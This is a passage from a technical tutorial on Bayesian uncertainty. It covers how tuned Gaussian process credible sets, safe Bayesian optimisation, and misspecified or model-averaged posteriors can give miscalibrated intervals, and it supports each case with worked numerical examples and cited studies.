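A larger a would keep more coefficients, but the marginal likelihood penalizes it. Because the prior variances fall exponentially, the prior can be wide enough for a later coefficient only if it is extremely wide for most of the earlier ones. The penalty for each extra coefficient therefore grows in proportion to log n, and tuning stops while the squared coefficients left out are still about log n times the noise variance. The squared bias then exceeds the total posterior variance by a factor of order log n, so the distance to the true function exceeds the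 radius of the ball by a factor of order √(log n), as in the theorem.

For example, suppose the i-th coefficient is i^(−3/2) and n is 10,000. The marginal likelihood typically peaks near a = 1.8, which keeps about the first 15 coefficients. The squared bias is then about 0.0018, and the total posterior variance is 0.0015. The 95% ball has a squared radius of about 0.0024, but the average squared distance from its centre to the true function is 0.0031.

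If the prior variances fell as a power of i instead, the penalty for each extra coefficient would not grow with n, so Hadji and Szabó attribute the oversmoothing to the exponential decay. The same decay suits analytic functions, which are so smooth that their coefficients also fall exponentially. For a class of these functions, they prove that the tuned credible balls have coverage tending to one once the user multiplies the radius by a large enough constant. The balls are also nearly as small as possible. But this class is much smaller than that of functions with a given finite smoothness.

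### Two repairs and a simulation

The first repair is to enlarge the credible ball by a factor of a constant times log n (the published version requires (log n)^(3/2) instead of log n). The second is to multiply the tuned value of a by log n, which makes the prior rougher, and then enlarge the ball by a constant factor. Hadji and Szabó prove that the second repair gives coverage tending to one for self-similar functions. In the example above, the second repair raises a from 1.8 to 16.6 and keeps about 106 coefficients. The squared bias falls to about 0.00004 and the posterior variance rises to 0.0106, so the ball's radius more than doubles.

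Hadji and Szabó tested both repairs on ordinary regression. They drew inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and added noise with a variance of 1/2. The procedure also had to estimate this variance. The true function's i-th coefficient was i^(−3/2) cos(i). They repeated each experiment 100 times and recorded how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true function's value at particular inputs. The table gives results for 100, 500 and 1,000 observations, in that order. The two rows for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, come from the published version.

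| Method | Coverage at the peak (x = 0.3188) | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard empirical Bayes | 1%, 1%, 0% | 84%, 69%, 57% | 98%, 92%, 97% | 0.40, 0.24, 0.18 |
| Intervals widened by log n | 96%, 98%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.82, 1.47, 1.25 |
| a multiplied by log n | 35%, 55%, 50% | 98%, 98%, 97% | 99%, 96%, 98% | 0.75, 0.53, 0.43 |
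| Matérn, smoothness tuned | 12%, 35%, 51% | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.63, 0.43, 0.34 |
| Matérn, length scale tuned | 8%, 30%, 47% | 98%, 100%, 100% | 99%, 100%, 100% | 0.52, 0.33, 0.26 |

The standard intervals almost never contain the function's highest value, even though they work well at x = 0.75. The peak is a sharp cusp where the high-frequency waves reinforce one another, so removing those waves flattens it. More data make the intervals narrower without improving their coverage there. A user who checked only the average coverage over all inputs could easily miss this failure, even though the peak may be what they are looking for.

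Widening the intervals by log n restores coverage but makes them four to seven times as wide. Hadji and Szabó prefer to multiply a by log n, which only about doubles the width, but the intervals still miss the peak about half the time or more. This is consistent with their theorem, which concerns the distance between whole functions and allows an extra constant that the simulation omits. The Matérn kernels give narrower intervals than rescaling a does, but they cover the peak less often with 100 or 500 observations and about equally often with 1,000. They are also slower, taking about three to four hours with 10,000 observations, compared with 25 minutes for the squared exponential kernel.

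The pattern was similar for categorical outcomes. With 500 observations, standard empirical Bayes covered the peak 12% of the time, compared with 89% at x = 0.25.

### Why no method can adapt completely

In general, no tuning method can give narrow intervals when the function is smooth, wide ones when it is rough, and correct coverage in both cases. A confidence set is honest over a class of functions if, at a given sample size, it contains the true function with at least the stated probability, whichever function in the class is the true one. Sniekers and van der Vaart explain that the worst functions in the class determine how large an honest set must be, even when the true function is much smoother.

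To see why, suppose n = 10,000 and the true function is smooth, with only ten nonzero coefficients. If we knew it was this smooth, we could estimate it with a squared error of about 0.001. A rougher function might have the same ten coefficients plus 10,000 high-frequency coefficients of size 0.0008, with random signs. Each of these is much smaller than the noise standard deviation of 0.01, and together they raise the sum of all 10,000 squared observations by less than half of that sum's standard deviation. No test can therefore reliably tell the two functions apart, but the squared distance between them is 0.0064.

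An honest 95% method must usually cover the rough function when that function is true. The data look nearly the same when the smooth function is true, so the method must then still report a set wide enough to include both functions more than half the time. A method that reports narrower sets for smooth functions will therefore miss some rough ones too often. This holds for every method, Bayesian or not.

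The way out is to exclude functions whose roughness is hidden in this way. Self-similarity is one such assumption. A weaker one is the polished tail condition, which requires that for some constants L and ρ and every sufficiently large N,

$$\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} f_i^2 \;\le\; L \sum_{i=N}^{\rho N} f_i^2$$

The total energy (sum of squares) of all the coefficients from N onwards can be at most L times that of the block starting at N. If the visible coefficients have become small, the hidden ones must be small too. The condition is meant to exclude the rough function in the example, because its coefficients vanish after the tenth and reappear at much higher frequencies.

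In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013), Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten argue that the condition is mild. It makes the estimation problem easier by at most a logarithmic factor, and almost every function drawn from the priors they study satisfies it, so anyone who believes one of those priors has already accepted the condition. That is a good reply to a committed Bayesian, but it doesn't help someone who doubts the prior, because the data can't verify an assumption about coefficients that the noise hides.

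Tuning can work well under the polished tail condition. Sniekers and van der Vaart study regression at fixed inputs with a prior such as Brownian motion, whose variances fall as a power of the frequency. They either put a hierarchical prior on its scale or choose the scale by empirical Bayes, maximising the marginal likelihood or minimising an estimate of the prediction error. For all three methods, the credible sets cover polished tail functions with probability tending to one, and their size adapts to the function's smoothness. The method based on prediction error adapts over twice as wide a range of smoothness as the other two.

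These sets also need to be enlarged by a constant factor, which the theorem does not specify. Unlike the factor for the squared exponential kernel, it does not have to grow with the sample size. Sniekers and van der Vaart also prove that intervals at single inputs, enlarged by a suitable constant, contain the function at any chosen fraction of the inputs, provided that the inputs are spread evenly enough relative to the prior. The guarantee is an average over the inputs, so the intervals can still miss a narrow peak.

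### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Errors in tuning can be dangerous when an algorithm uses the predictive variance to decide what it may do. Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate, using a Gaussian process to choose each new input. Engineers use safe versions of it to tune robot controllers, where a bad setting could damage the machine. The best-known safe algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It computes a band around the posterior mean μ(x), where σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation of the function:

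$$\mu(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

The method tries an input only if the lower end of the band, together with a limit on the function's slope, implies a value above a safety threshold. For a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0, the lower end is above the threshold if β is 2 (3 − 2 = 1) but below it if β is 4 (3 − 4 = −1).

A valid β must make the band contain the whole function at every step with high probability, such as 99%. The usual formula adds a term for the noise to an upper limit B on the function's norm. This norm, which depends on the kernel, measures how large and how rough a function is. With a kernel of prior variance 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 10 has norm 10, and functions with more high-frequency variation have larger norms. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that if B is correct, the guarantee holds even when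 an adversary chooses the function.

But nobody knows B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* and found no way to derive a numerical limit from realistic engineering knowledge. To their knowledge, every implementation had used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

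They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with norm 10, using the correct kernel and running each algorithm 10,000 times per function. The target was at most a 1% chance of an unsafe evaluation. In the table, performance is how far the value at the best input found gets from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

| Setting | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
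|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and an engineer has only one. With B set to a quarter of its true value, more than 13% of runs were unsafe for the worst function, although the average across functions was below 1% and so appeared to meet the target. Setting B too high is safe but often useless, because the band becomes so wide that the algorithm can't find any new input to try.

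A wrong length scale can cause the same harm. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale of a Matérn kernel four times too long, SafeOpt again made unsafe evaluations. They report unsafe runs in 12.57% of all cases but in only 9.43% for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the overall rate, but both are far above the 1% target. The engineer can't tune the length scale beforehand, because tuning requires evaluations that must themselves be safe.

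Later researchers have tried to estimate the norm during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) does so assuming only that the norm is finite. Using the fitted function's norm as the estimate is unsafe because it is usually smaller than the true function's norm, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) explains. The algorithm in that paper therefore deliberately overestimates the norm, and the paper proves a safety guarantee for it. Such a guarantee still requires an assumption about the function between the observations, since a finite number of noisy measurements can't rule out a narrow spike. Other recent papers, such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), still assume that the norm is known.

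Researchers are also studying unknown hyperparameters in optimisation that aims to avoid rare but severe losses. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for this task relied on known kernel hyperparameters, and presents what it describes as the first algorithm whose performance guarantee does not require them to be known.

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is to stop using the variance to determine which inputs are safe. Their algorithm, LoSBO, instead needs limits on the size of the noise and on how steeply the function can change. For example, if a measurement gives 5 and the noise is at most 0.5, the true value is at least 4.5. If the function also changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and the safety threshold is 0, every input within 1.5 units is safe. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe input to try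 next, so a badly tuned kernel can waste evaluations without making any of them unsafe.

The guarantee depends on the two limits being correct. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, which no engineer could do in practice. They argue that engineers are still much better able to judge how fast a quantity can change than to guess its norm.

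## When the assumed form or noise is wrong

Tuning a model's hyperparameters doesn't change its form, which can also be wrong. The regression worked by hand earlier assumed a straight line through the origin with noise of variance 1. Suppose its outcomes of 1 and 4 at inputs 1 and 2 came from the curve y = x², with noise of variance 1 that happened to be zero both times. At x = 10, the model predicts 15 with a standard deviation of 4.2, but the curve's value is 100, about 20 standard deviations higher.

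### More data, the same error

Suppose we collect more observations, half at x = 1 and half at x = 2. If we ignore chance variation in the outcomes, the model's predictions at x = 10 are as follows.

| Observations | Prediction | Epistemic standard deviation | Predictive standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 82.4 |
| 200 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 82.0 |
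| 2,000 | 18.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 82.0 |

The epistemic part shrinks to zero, but the error hardly changes. With 2,000 observations, the truth is 81 predictive standard deviations from the prediction.

The posterior for the slope converges to the pseudo-true parameter, the value whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. For a normal model with fixed noise, this is the slope that minimises the average squared distance between the line and the curve at the observed inputs. Here, minimising (1 − w)² + (4 − 2w)² gives a slope of 1.8. The error at x = 10 therefore comes partly from the distance between the estimated slope and 1.8, which the epistemic variance measures and more data reduce. The rest comes from the distance between the line with slope 1.8 and the curve, which stays at 82 and is not represented by any term in the predictive variance.

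To see why the posterior concentrates, compare any parameter value θ with the pseudo-true value θ*. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their posterior probabilities by p(y | θ)/p(y | θ*). The logarithm of the ratio is a sum of n such terms plus a constant from the prior, so by the law of large numbers

$$\frac1n \log\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta^* \mid y)} \;\to\; -\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})\big]$$

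where g is the true distribution. The right-hand side is negative for every θ that fits worse than θ*, so its relative probability falls exponentially. A slope of 2, for example, has a divergence 0.05 larger than a slope of 1.8. After 1,000 observations, the posterior typically favours 1.8 by a factor of around e⁵⁰. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, and it gives the best line nearly all the probability even though no line is right.

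Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior also concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the truth in many models with infinitely many parameters. The result requires conditions on the prior and on the size of the model. The next section describes how this convergence can fail when a Bayesian averages over models.

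White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, show the same effect with a straight line fitted to noisy values of sin(x). As the number of observations rises from 15 to 50 to 250, the band of plausible lines narrows, but the line gets no closer to the curve. They also fitted lines to 40 values of 2xᵖ + 1. As they increased p to make the curve bend more, the fitted line moved, but the predictive intervals from standard inference stayed about as wide.

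More flexible models can also fail like this. Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2, and its error band missed much of the true function in the gap. When they added five more points and refitted the process, its standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, because the calculation did not account for how badly the first band had missed the true function.

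### What "closest" means

The pseudo-true parameter depends on where the observations are. If half of them had been at input 1 and half at input 10, the best slope would have been 9.9. The prediction at x = 10 would then have been almost right, but the prediction at x = 5 would have been about 50, when the true value is 25. In a correctly specified model, the choice of inputs affects how quickly we learn the parameter but not which value we learn.

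The best-fitting, or pseudo-true, parameter can also depend heavily on a few strange observations. Jewson traces this to the logarithm in the KL divergence. As the probability a model gives an outcome approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, which pulls the best-fitting parameter towards outliers. Suppose an operator measures one rod 10,000 times, and a typing error adds 100 mm to 1% of the readings. With normal noise, the pseudo-true length is the average reading, which is 1 mm too long. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.01 mm, so the posterior is tightly concentrated around a length that is wrong by 100 standard deviations. Replacing the normal noise with a heavier-tailed distribution would remove most of this error.

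The pseudo-true parameter may give the correct value for one quantity and the wrong value for another. *Model misspecification, Bayesian versus credibility estimation, and Gibbs posteriors* (Hong and Martin, 2019) describes an actuary who models insurance claims with a gamma distribution of shape 3 and an unknown rate, when the claims actually follow a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail. As the data accumulate, the model's estimate of the average claim converges to the correct value of 4.48, but its estimate of the 95th percentile converges to 9.4 instead of 14.1. About 11% of claims exceed 9.4, compared with the 5% the model predicts. An insurer could use this model to set an average premium but not to decide how much money to keep for large claims.

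### Two variances that should match

Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is correct and the sample is large, the posterior is about as wide as the spread of the estimate across repeated data sets. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved a version for wrong models in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. In that version, the posterior's width can differ from the spread of the estimate.

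The theorem uses two matrices. The score s(y) is the gradient of log p(y | θ) at θ*, and it measures how strongly an observation y pulls the parameter away from θ*, and in which direction. The matrices are

$$H = -\mathbb{E}_g\big[\nabla^2 \log p(y \mid \theta^*)\big], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_g\big[s(y)\,s(y)^\top\big]$$

Here H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and V is the covariance of the scores. Both averages are over the true distribution g. For large n, the posterior is approximately

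$$\theta \mid y \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \frac{H^{-1}}{n}\right)$$

whereas over repeated data sets the maximum likelihood estimate has the distribution

$$\hat\theta \;\approx\; N\!\left(\theta^*,\; \frac{H^{-1} V H^{-1}}{n}\right)$$

Statisticians call the second covariance the sandwich, because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

The first formula follows from the shape of the likelihood. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of n observations is approximately a constant minus

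$$\frac n2\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The prior is again nearly flat over the width of the peak, so the posterior is proportional to the exponential of this expression, which makes it a normal density with covariance H⁻¹/n. Its width depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood at the peak, so a sharp peak gives a narrow posterior even if another data set would put the peak somewhere else.

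How much the peak moves depends on the scores. At θ̂ the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero. Expanding that gradient around θ* gives

$$0 \approx \sum_{i=1}^n s(y_i) - nH(\hat\theta - \theta^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta - \theta^* \approx H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(y_i)$$

The scores have mean zero under g because θ* maximises the expected log-probability. If the observations are independent, the mean of n scores has covariance V/n, and multiplying this by H⁻¹ on both sides gives the sandwich covariance, H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n.

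In a correct model, the two covariances are equal because H = V. The reason is an identity that holds for any smooth density p:

$$-\nabla^2 \log p = s\,s^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}$$

If the outcomes come from p, the average of the last term is the second derivative of ∫p dy. This integral is always 1, so the average is zero, and H and V both equal the Fisher information. If the outcomes come from some other distribution, the average need not be zero, and H and V usually differ.

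The version of the theorem for wrong models keeps the original's conditions on the prior and on the smoothness of the likelihood. It also requires a single closest parameter value in the interior of the parameter space and a posterior that concentrates at the usual rate of 1/√n. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the technical smoothness conditions with concavity of the log-likelihood and the log-prior. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) state in *Variational bagging* that no unbiased estimator of the pseudo-true parameter can have a smaller covariance than the sandwich under misspecification, so the sandwich's extra spread does not come from a poor choice of estimator.

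### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

The simplest case is the faulty gauge from the first section, now with many readings. The operator assumes a noise variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. For one reading y of a rod of length θ, the log-likelihood is −(y − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Its second derivative is −1, so H = 1. The score is y − θ, which has variance 4, so V = 4.

The posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 2/√n. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the estimate, or 0.98 actual standard deviations. A normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of the true value 67% of the time, so the interval has 67% coverage instead of 95%. More readings do not improve the coverage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

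Kleijn and van der Vaart use this model to show that the coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1:

| True noise variance (assumed to be 1) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 25 | 30% |

In the first row, the intervals are twice as wide as they need to be. That is safer than making them too narrow, but the operator might scrap good rods or take four times as many readings as the job requires.

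A single posterior can be too narrow for one quantity and too wide for another. Suppose the operator measures two rods together many times. The gauge's errors have variance 1, as he assumes, but they have a correlation of 0.8 within each pair because room temperature affects both readings. He treats them as independent. The shared error does not cancel in the average of the two lengths, so his 95% interval for the average contains the true value only 86% of the time. It mostly cancels in the difference, so his 95% interval for the difference contains the true value more than 99.99% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also notes that the variance for any particular combination of parameters can be larger than, equal to or smaller than its sandwich counterpart. Multiplying the posterior covariance by a single factor could not correct both of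 the operator's intervals. A later section describes posteriors that adjust the full covariance.

The actuary's gamma model has the same problem even for the average claim, which it estimates correctly in the limit. The variance of a claim is 6.7 under the fitted model, but the true variance is 34.5. By the two formulas, the 95% credible interval for the average claim therefore contains the true average only 61% of the time in large samples.

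### What refitting the noise repairs

One remedy for the faulty gauge is to treat the noise variance as unknown. With enough readings, the posterior for the variance concentrates near 4, and the intervals for both the length and the next reading become correct. This works because the assumed size of the errors was the only mistake in the model.

For the line fitted to the curve, the remedy works on average over the observed inputs. With many observations, the fitted noise variance is 1.4, which is 1 from the real noise plus 0.4 from the average squared distance between line and curve. The 95% predictive intervals then contain the outcome 93% of the time at input 1 and 97% of the time at input 2, which averages 95%. A check on new data from the same inputs would find nothing wrong with the overall coverage. At x = 10, though, the error is still 82, while the predictive standard deviation is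 only 1.2.

The sandwich estimate is no better here. If each input is 1 or 2 with equal probability and there are 2,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x = 10 is 0.14, and the sandwich value is 0.16. The sandwich value correctly describes how much the fitted line would vary between data sets. But those lines all miss the curve by about 82 at x = 10, so a valid interval for the pseudo-true slope is of little use for predicting the outcome there.

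Fitting a single noise variance also fails when the noise depends on the input. Suppose the true function is a line through the origin, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise variance at input x is x². The average noise variance is 1, so the fitted constant converges to 1. For the slope, H is the average of x², which is 1, and V is the average of x² times the noise variance, which is the average of x⁴, or 3. The 95% interval for the slope therefore contains the true slope only 74% of the time. The predictive intervals contain almost 94% of outcomes overall, but more than 99.9% at x = 0.5 and only 49% at x = 3.

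In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 regressions, each with 100 observations and noise that grew with the size of one input. The 95% interval for that input's coefficient contained the true value 69% of the time. But in their comparison case, where the model was supposed to be correct, the intervals for the three coefficients contained the true values only 84% to 85% of the time. This is close to what we would get if the real noise variance were 2 but the posterior were computed with a variance of 1. The 69% may therefore reflect noise of the wrong overall size as well as noise that depends on the input.

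Dependence between observations is harder to notice, because each observation can look normal on its own. Suppose a software fault saves each of 100 gauge readings four times. The 400 records have the same spread as the original readings, so the fitted noise variance is correct. But the model treats them as 400 independent readings, so its standard deviation for the length is half what it should be. The coverage is again 67%. Real data rarely contain exact copies, but measurements taken close together in time or space often share part of their error.

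### The simple machine

In science and engineering, model parameters often have a physical meaning, and a wrong form can concentrate the posterior around a false value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied this with an imaginary "simple machine". In their model, an effort x produces work βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction, but the real machine also loses some work to friction. Model discrepancy is the difference between reality and a model at its true parameter values. When the analysis ignores it, the posterior for β becomes narrow around the wrong value.

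We can reproduce the effect with a small calculation. Suppose the true efficiency is 0.65, and friction reduces the work to

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}$$

We measure the work once at each of the efforts 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a known noise standard deviation of 0.05. With a flat prior on β, and measurement errors that happen to be zero, the posterior mean is 0.558 and the 95% interval is 0.540 to 0.576. The true efficiency is ten posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. Yet the four measurements would give the engineer little reason to doubt the model, because the fitted line misses each by less than 0.07, which is not surprising with this much noise.

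With 100 measurements at each effort, the interval narrows to 0.556–0.560. By then a residual plot would clearly show the curve, but the posterior for β would not.

Whether the result is harmful depends on how the engineer will use β. O'Hagan (2016) distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters in the lecture slides *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*. If β is only a setting that makes the model's output match the machine, 0.558 is a good choice for efforts between 1 and 4. If the engineer wants the friction-free efficiency, perhaps to design another machine, the interval is badly misleading.

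### Adding a discrepancy term

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a remedy in their 2001 paper *Bayesian calibration of computer models*. They add an unknown function δ to the model. For the simple machine, the i-th measurement becomes

$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where ε is the measurement noise and δ has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. According to the slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), Kennedy and O'Hagan claimed that this acknowledges the extra uncertainty and reduces overfitting of the model's parameters.

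The discrepancy term works well at inputs where there are data. When a line is again fitted to y = x², with 100 observations at each of inputs 1 and 2 but no discrepancy term, the posterior mean of the function's value at input 1 is about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Adding a discrepancy term with prior variance 10 and length scale 1 changes the mean to 1.0, the correct value, and the standard deviation to 0.1.

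With the discrepancy term δ(x) in the model, the data no longer determine β. If we raise β by 0.1 and subtract 0.1x from δ(x), the model makes the same predictions. Even unlimited measurements would reveal only the sum βx + δ(x), so the posterior for β depends on which discrepancies are plausible under the prior. The *Discussion* in the documentation for the statistics package mogp-emulator adds that the discrepancy has no true value of its own. It is a simple statistical description of a very complex difference, so the modeller has to decide which features of that difference matter.

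Predictions away from the data also depend on the prior on the discrepancy. The next table shows the predicted outcome at x = 10 for different choices of this prior, using the original two observations, 1 and 4.

| Prior variance and length scale of δ | Posterior mean slope | Prediction at x = 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy | 1.50 | 15.0 | 6.8 to 23.2 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.54 | 5.4 | −12.5 to 23.4 |
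| 10 and 10 | 1.06 | 11.7 | −2.3 to 25.7 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −64.9 to 65.1 |
| 1,000 and 10 | 0.23 | 17.5 | −12.7 to 47.7 |

Every discrepancy term widens the interval, but none of the resulting intervals contains 100. When the discrepancy has a large variance and a short length scale, it explains the observations by itself, and the slope returns to its prior mean of zero. A large enough prior variance would bring 100 into the interval, but the two observations give no reason to choose one that large.

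Modellers are therefore advised to use everything they know about the physical system when choosing priors for the parameter and the discrepancy. For the simple machine, an engineer might know that friction has no effect at very small efforts and that the loss grows roughly as the square of the effort. She could then use δ(x) = −cx² with an unknown c. With the same four measurements, the estimate of β becomes 0.641, with a 95% interval of 0.567 to 0.715, which contains the true value of 0.65. The interval is four times as wide as before because the engineer is now also estimating the friction.

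However, the true loss is not exactly proportional to x². With 100 measurements at each effort, the interval would be 0.633 to 0.648 and would miss the true value again, though by far less than before. A better description of the discrepancy reduces the error, but with more data the posterior still contracts around a value that is off by the error that remains.

### A contaminant in groundwater

White and colleagues argue that existing discrepancy models are inadequate for predictions under conditions very different from those in the data. A correction added to a model's output doesn't specify how the correction should change under those conditions. They recommend putting the uncertain term inside the physical equations instead, where it represents the particular assumption the modeller doubts.

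White and colleagues use the example of a contaminant carried by groundwater through uneven rock and soil. The contaminant moves with the water at an average velocity, diffuses at the scale of the pores, and disperses because the water moves faster along some paths than others. The researchers simulated its concentration with all three processes, then tried to infer the velocity and the diffusion coefficient from 64 noisy measurements taken along the flow at a single time.

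White and colleagues' first model left out dispersion, so it could account for its effects only through the other two parameters. The posterior for both parameters concentrated far from the values used in the simulation. The predictive intervals were also too narrow to describe the measurements used to fit the model. In this case an engineer could have caught the problem by comparing the predictions with the data, and they name poor coverage and lopsided residuals as warning signs.

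The second model included a dispersion term with two unknown parameters, one for its strength and one for how far its effects reach. It predicted better, but standard inference still gave intervals that were too narrow, because the term only approximates the real dispersion.

One way to stop this contraction is to give the parameters of the added term a distribution of their own and infer that distribution from the data. Even if the posterior becomes certain about the distribution, the distribution itself can remain wide. White and colleagues object that the data often can't identify this distribution, so the method needs a very informative prior that modellers can rarely justify. They instead changed the rule for computing the posterior, which a later section covers. For the first model, this gave less biased parameter estimates and intervals that contained the measurements, although the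 estimated diffusion coefficient was still somewhat wrong.

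## When averaging over models makes predictions worse

The straight line failed at x = 10 because the model allowed only straight lines. An obvious remedy is to list several possible forms and let the data decide between them. Bayesian model averaging does this by treating the choice of model as one more unknown:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k} p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k)\,p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) \propto p(M_k)\,p(y \mid M_k)$$

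Each model M_k makes a prediction, and the average weights these predictions by the models' posterior probabilities. The factor p(y | M_k) is the marginal likelihood, used here to compare whole models instead of length scales.

Suppose we give equal prior probability to the line y = wx and the curve y = wx², with a standard normal prior on w in both. After we observe y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2, the curve has a posterior probability of 67%. At x = 10, the line predicts 15 and the curve predicts 94. Weighting them by posterior probability gives an average of 69, with a standard deviation of 42. The true value of 100 is less than one standard deviation from this average, but 20 standard deviations from the prediction of the line alone.

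The averaging works here because the true form is on the list. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues point out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) that model averaging is optimal on average over the prior if the prior is correct. If the true process is not on the list, the posterior eventually concentrates on the single closest model, just as it does with parameter values. People therefore hope that a long enough list will contain a close enough model and that the other models will do no harm.

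### Fifty points at the origin

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case in which including the other models makes predictions much worse. To generate each data point, they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and draw y from a normal distribution with mean 0. If it lands tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0).

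The models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each assuming normal noise with the same variance at every x. Only this assumption about the noise is wrong, since the true average outcome is y = 0 everywhere and every model includes that flat line. Of all the distributions in the models, the flat line with half the variance of the real noise is closest to the truth in KL divergence. It also has the lowest squared error, and its variance equals its actual mean squared error. The simplest model contains this distribution and has a prior probability of about 56% in the paper's model-averaging experiments.

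With 100 data points, about 50 of them at the origin, standard Bayes still overfits. Most of the posterior probability goes to complicated polynomials that follow the noise, and their average has a much larger squared error than the flat line. When Grünwald and van Ommen fitted the same models to the noisy points alone, the predictions were very good, so the overfitting came from adding the points at the origin, which lie exactly on the correct line.

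Their main experiment replaces the powers of x with 50 independent inputs, of which only the first four affect the outcome. Half the points are again exactly zero in every input and in the outcome, and the noise variance for the rest is 0.05. The lowest achievable squared error is 0.025. Over 30 runs, standard Bayes had a far higher error at moderate sample sizes and favoured models with too many inputs. Its predicted squared error was also smaller than its actual squared error.

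In the control run, the noise variance was 0.025 at every point, so the models' assumption was true. Standard Bayes then did very well on all three measures, and extending the list from 50 to 100 inputs made almost no difference. When the noise assumption was wrong, the problem lasted longer with 100 inputs than with 50.

### How bad models can have a good average

The marginal likelihood is a record of predictions. By the definition of conditional probability,

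$$\log p(y \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M)$$

The log marginal likelihood is a sum with one term for each outcome. Each term is the log of the outcome's average probability under the posterior given the earlier outcomes. A model can therefore have a high marginal likelihood because the average of its functions' predictions is good, even if each function predicts badly on its own.

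In the polynomial experiment, the points at the origin force all the plausible polynomials to pass close to zero there, but the polynomials disagree elsewhere. Averaging their predictions therefore gives a small variance at x = 0 and a larger one at other inputs, which resembles the real noise pattern. No single distribution on the list can match that pattern, because each has the same variance everywhere.

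The next table shows the effect with invented variances for the mixture. Away from zero, the real noise has variance 0.05, as in the main experiment.

| | Flat line, best constant noise | Mixture of polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| Stated variance at x = 0 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Stated variance elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error over all points | 0.025 | 0.05 |
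| Average log density at x = 0 | 0.93 | 2.08 |
| Average log density elsewhere | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| Average log density over all points | 0.43 | 0.90 |

The mixture has twice the squared error, but its log density is higher by 0.48 per point. If that advantage lasted for 100 points, it would multiply the posterior odds by about e⁴⁸, so a prior probability of 56% on the simplest model would make no difference.

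The individual polynomials in this mixture predict much worse than their average. A typical one has a noise variance of 0.0025 everywhere but misses the noisy points by far more than that variance implies, so its average log density is about −18.

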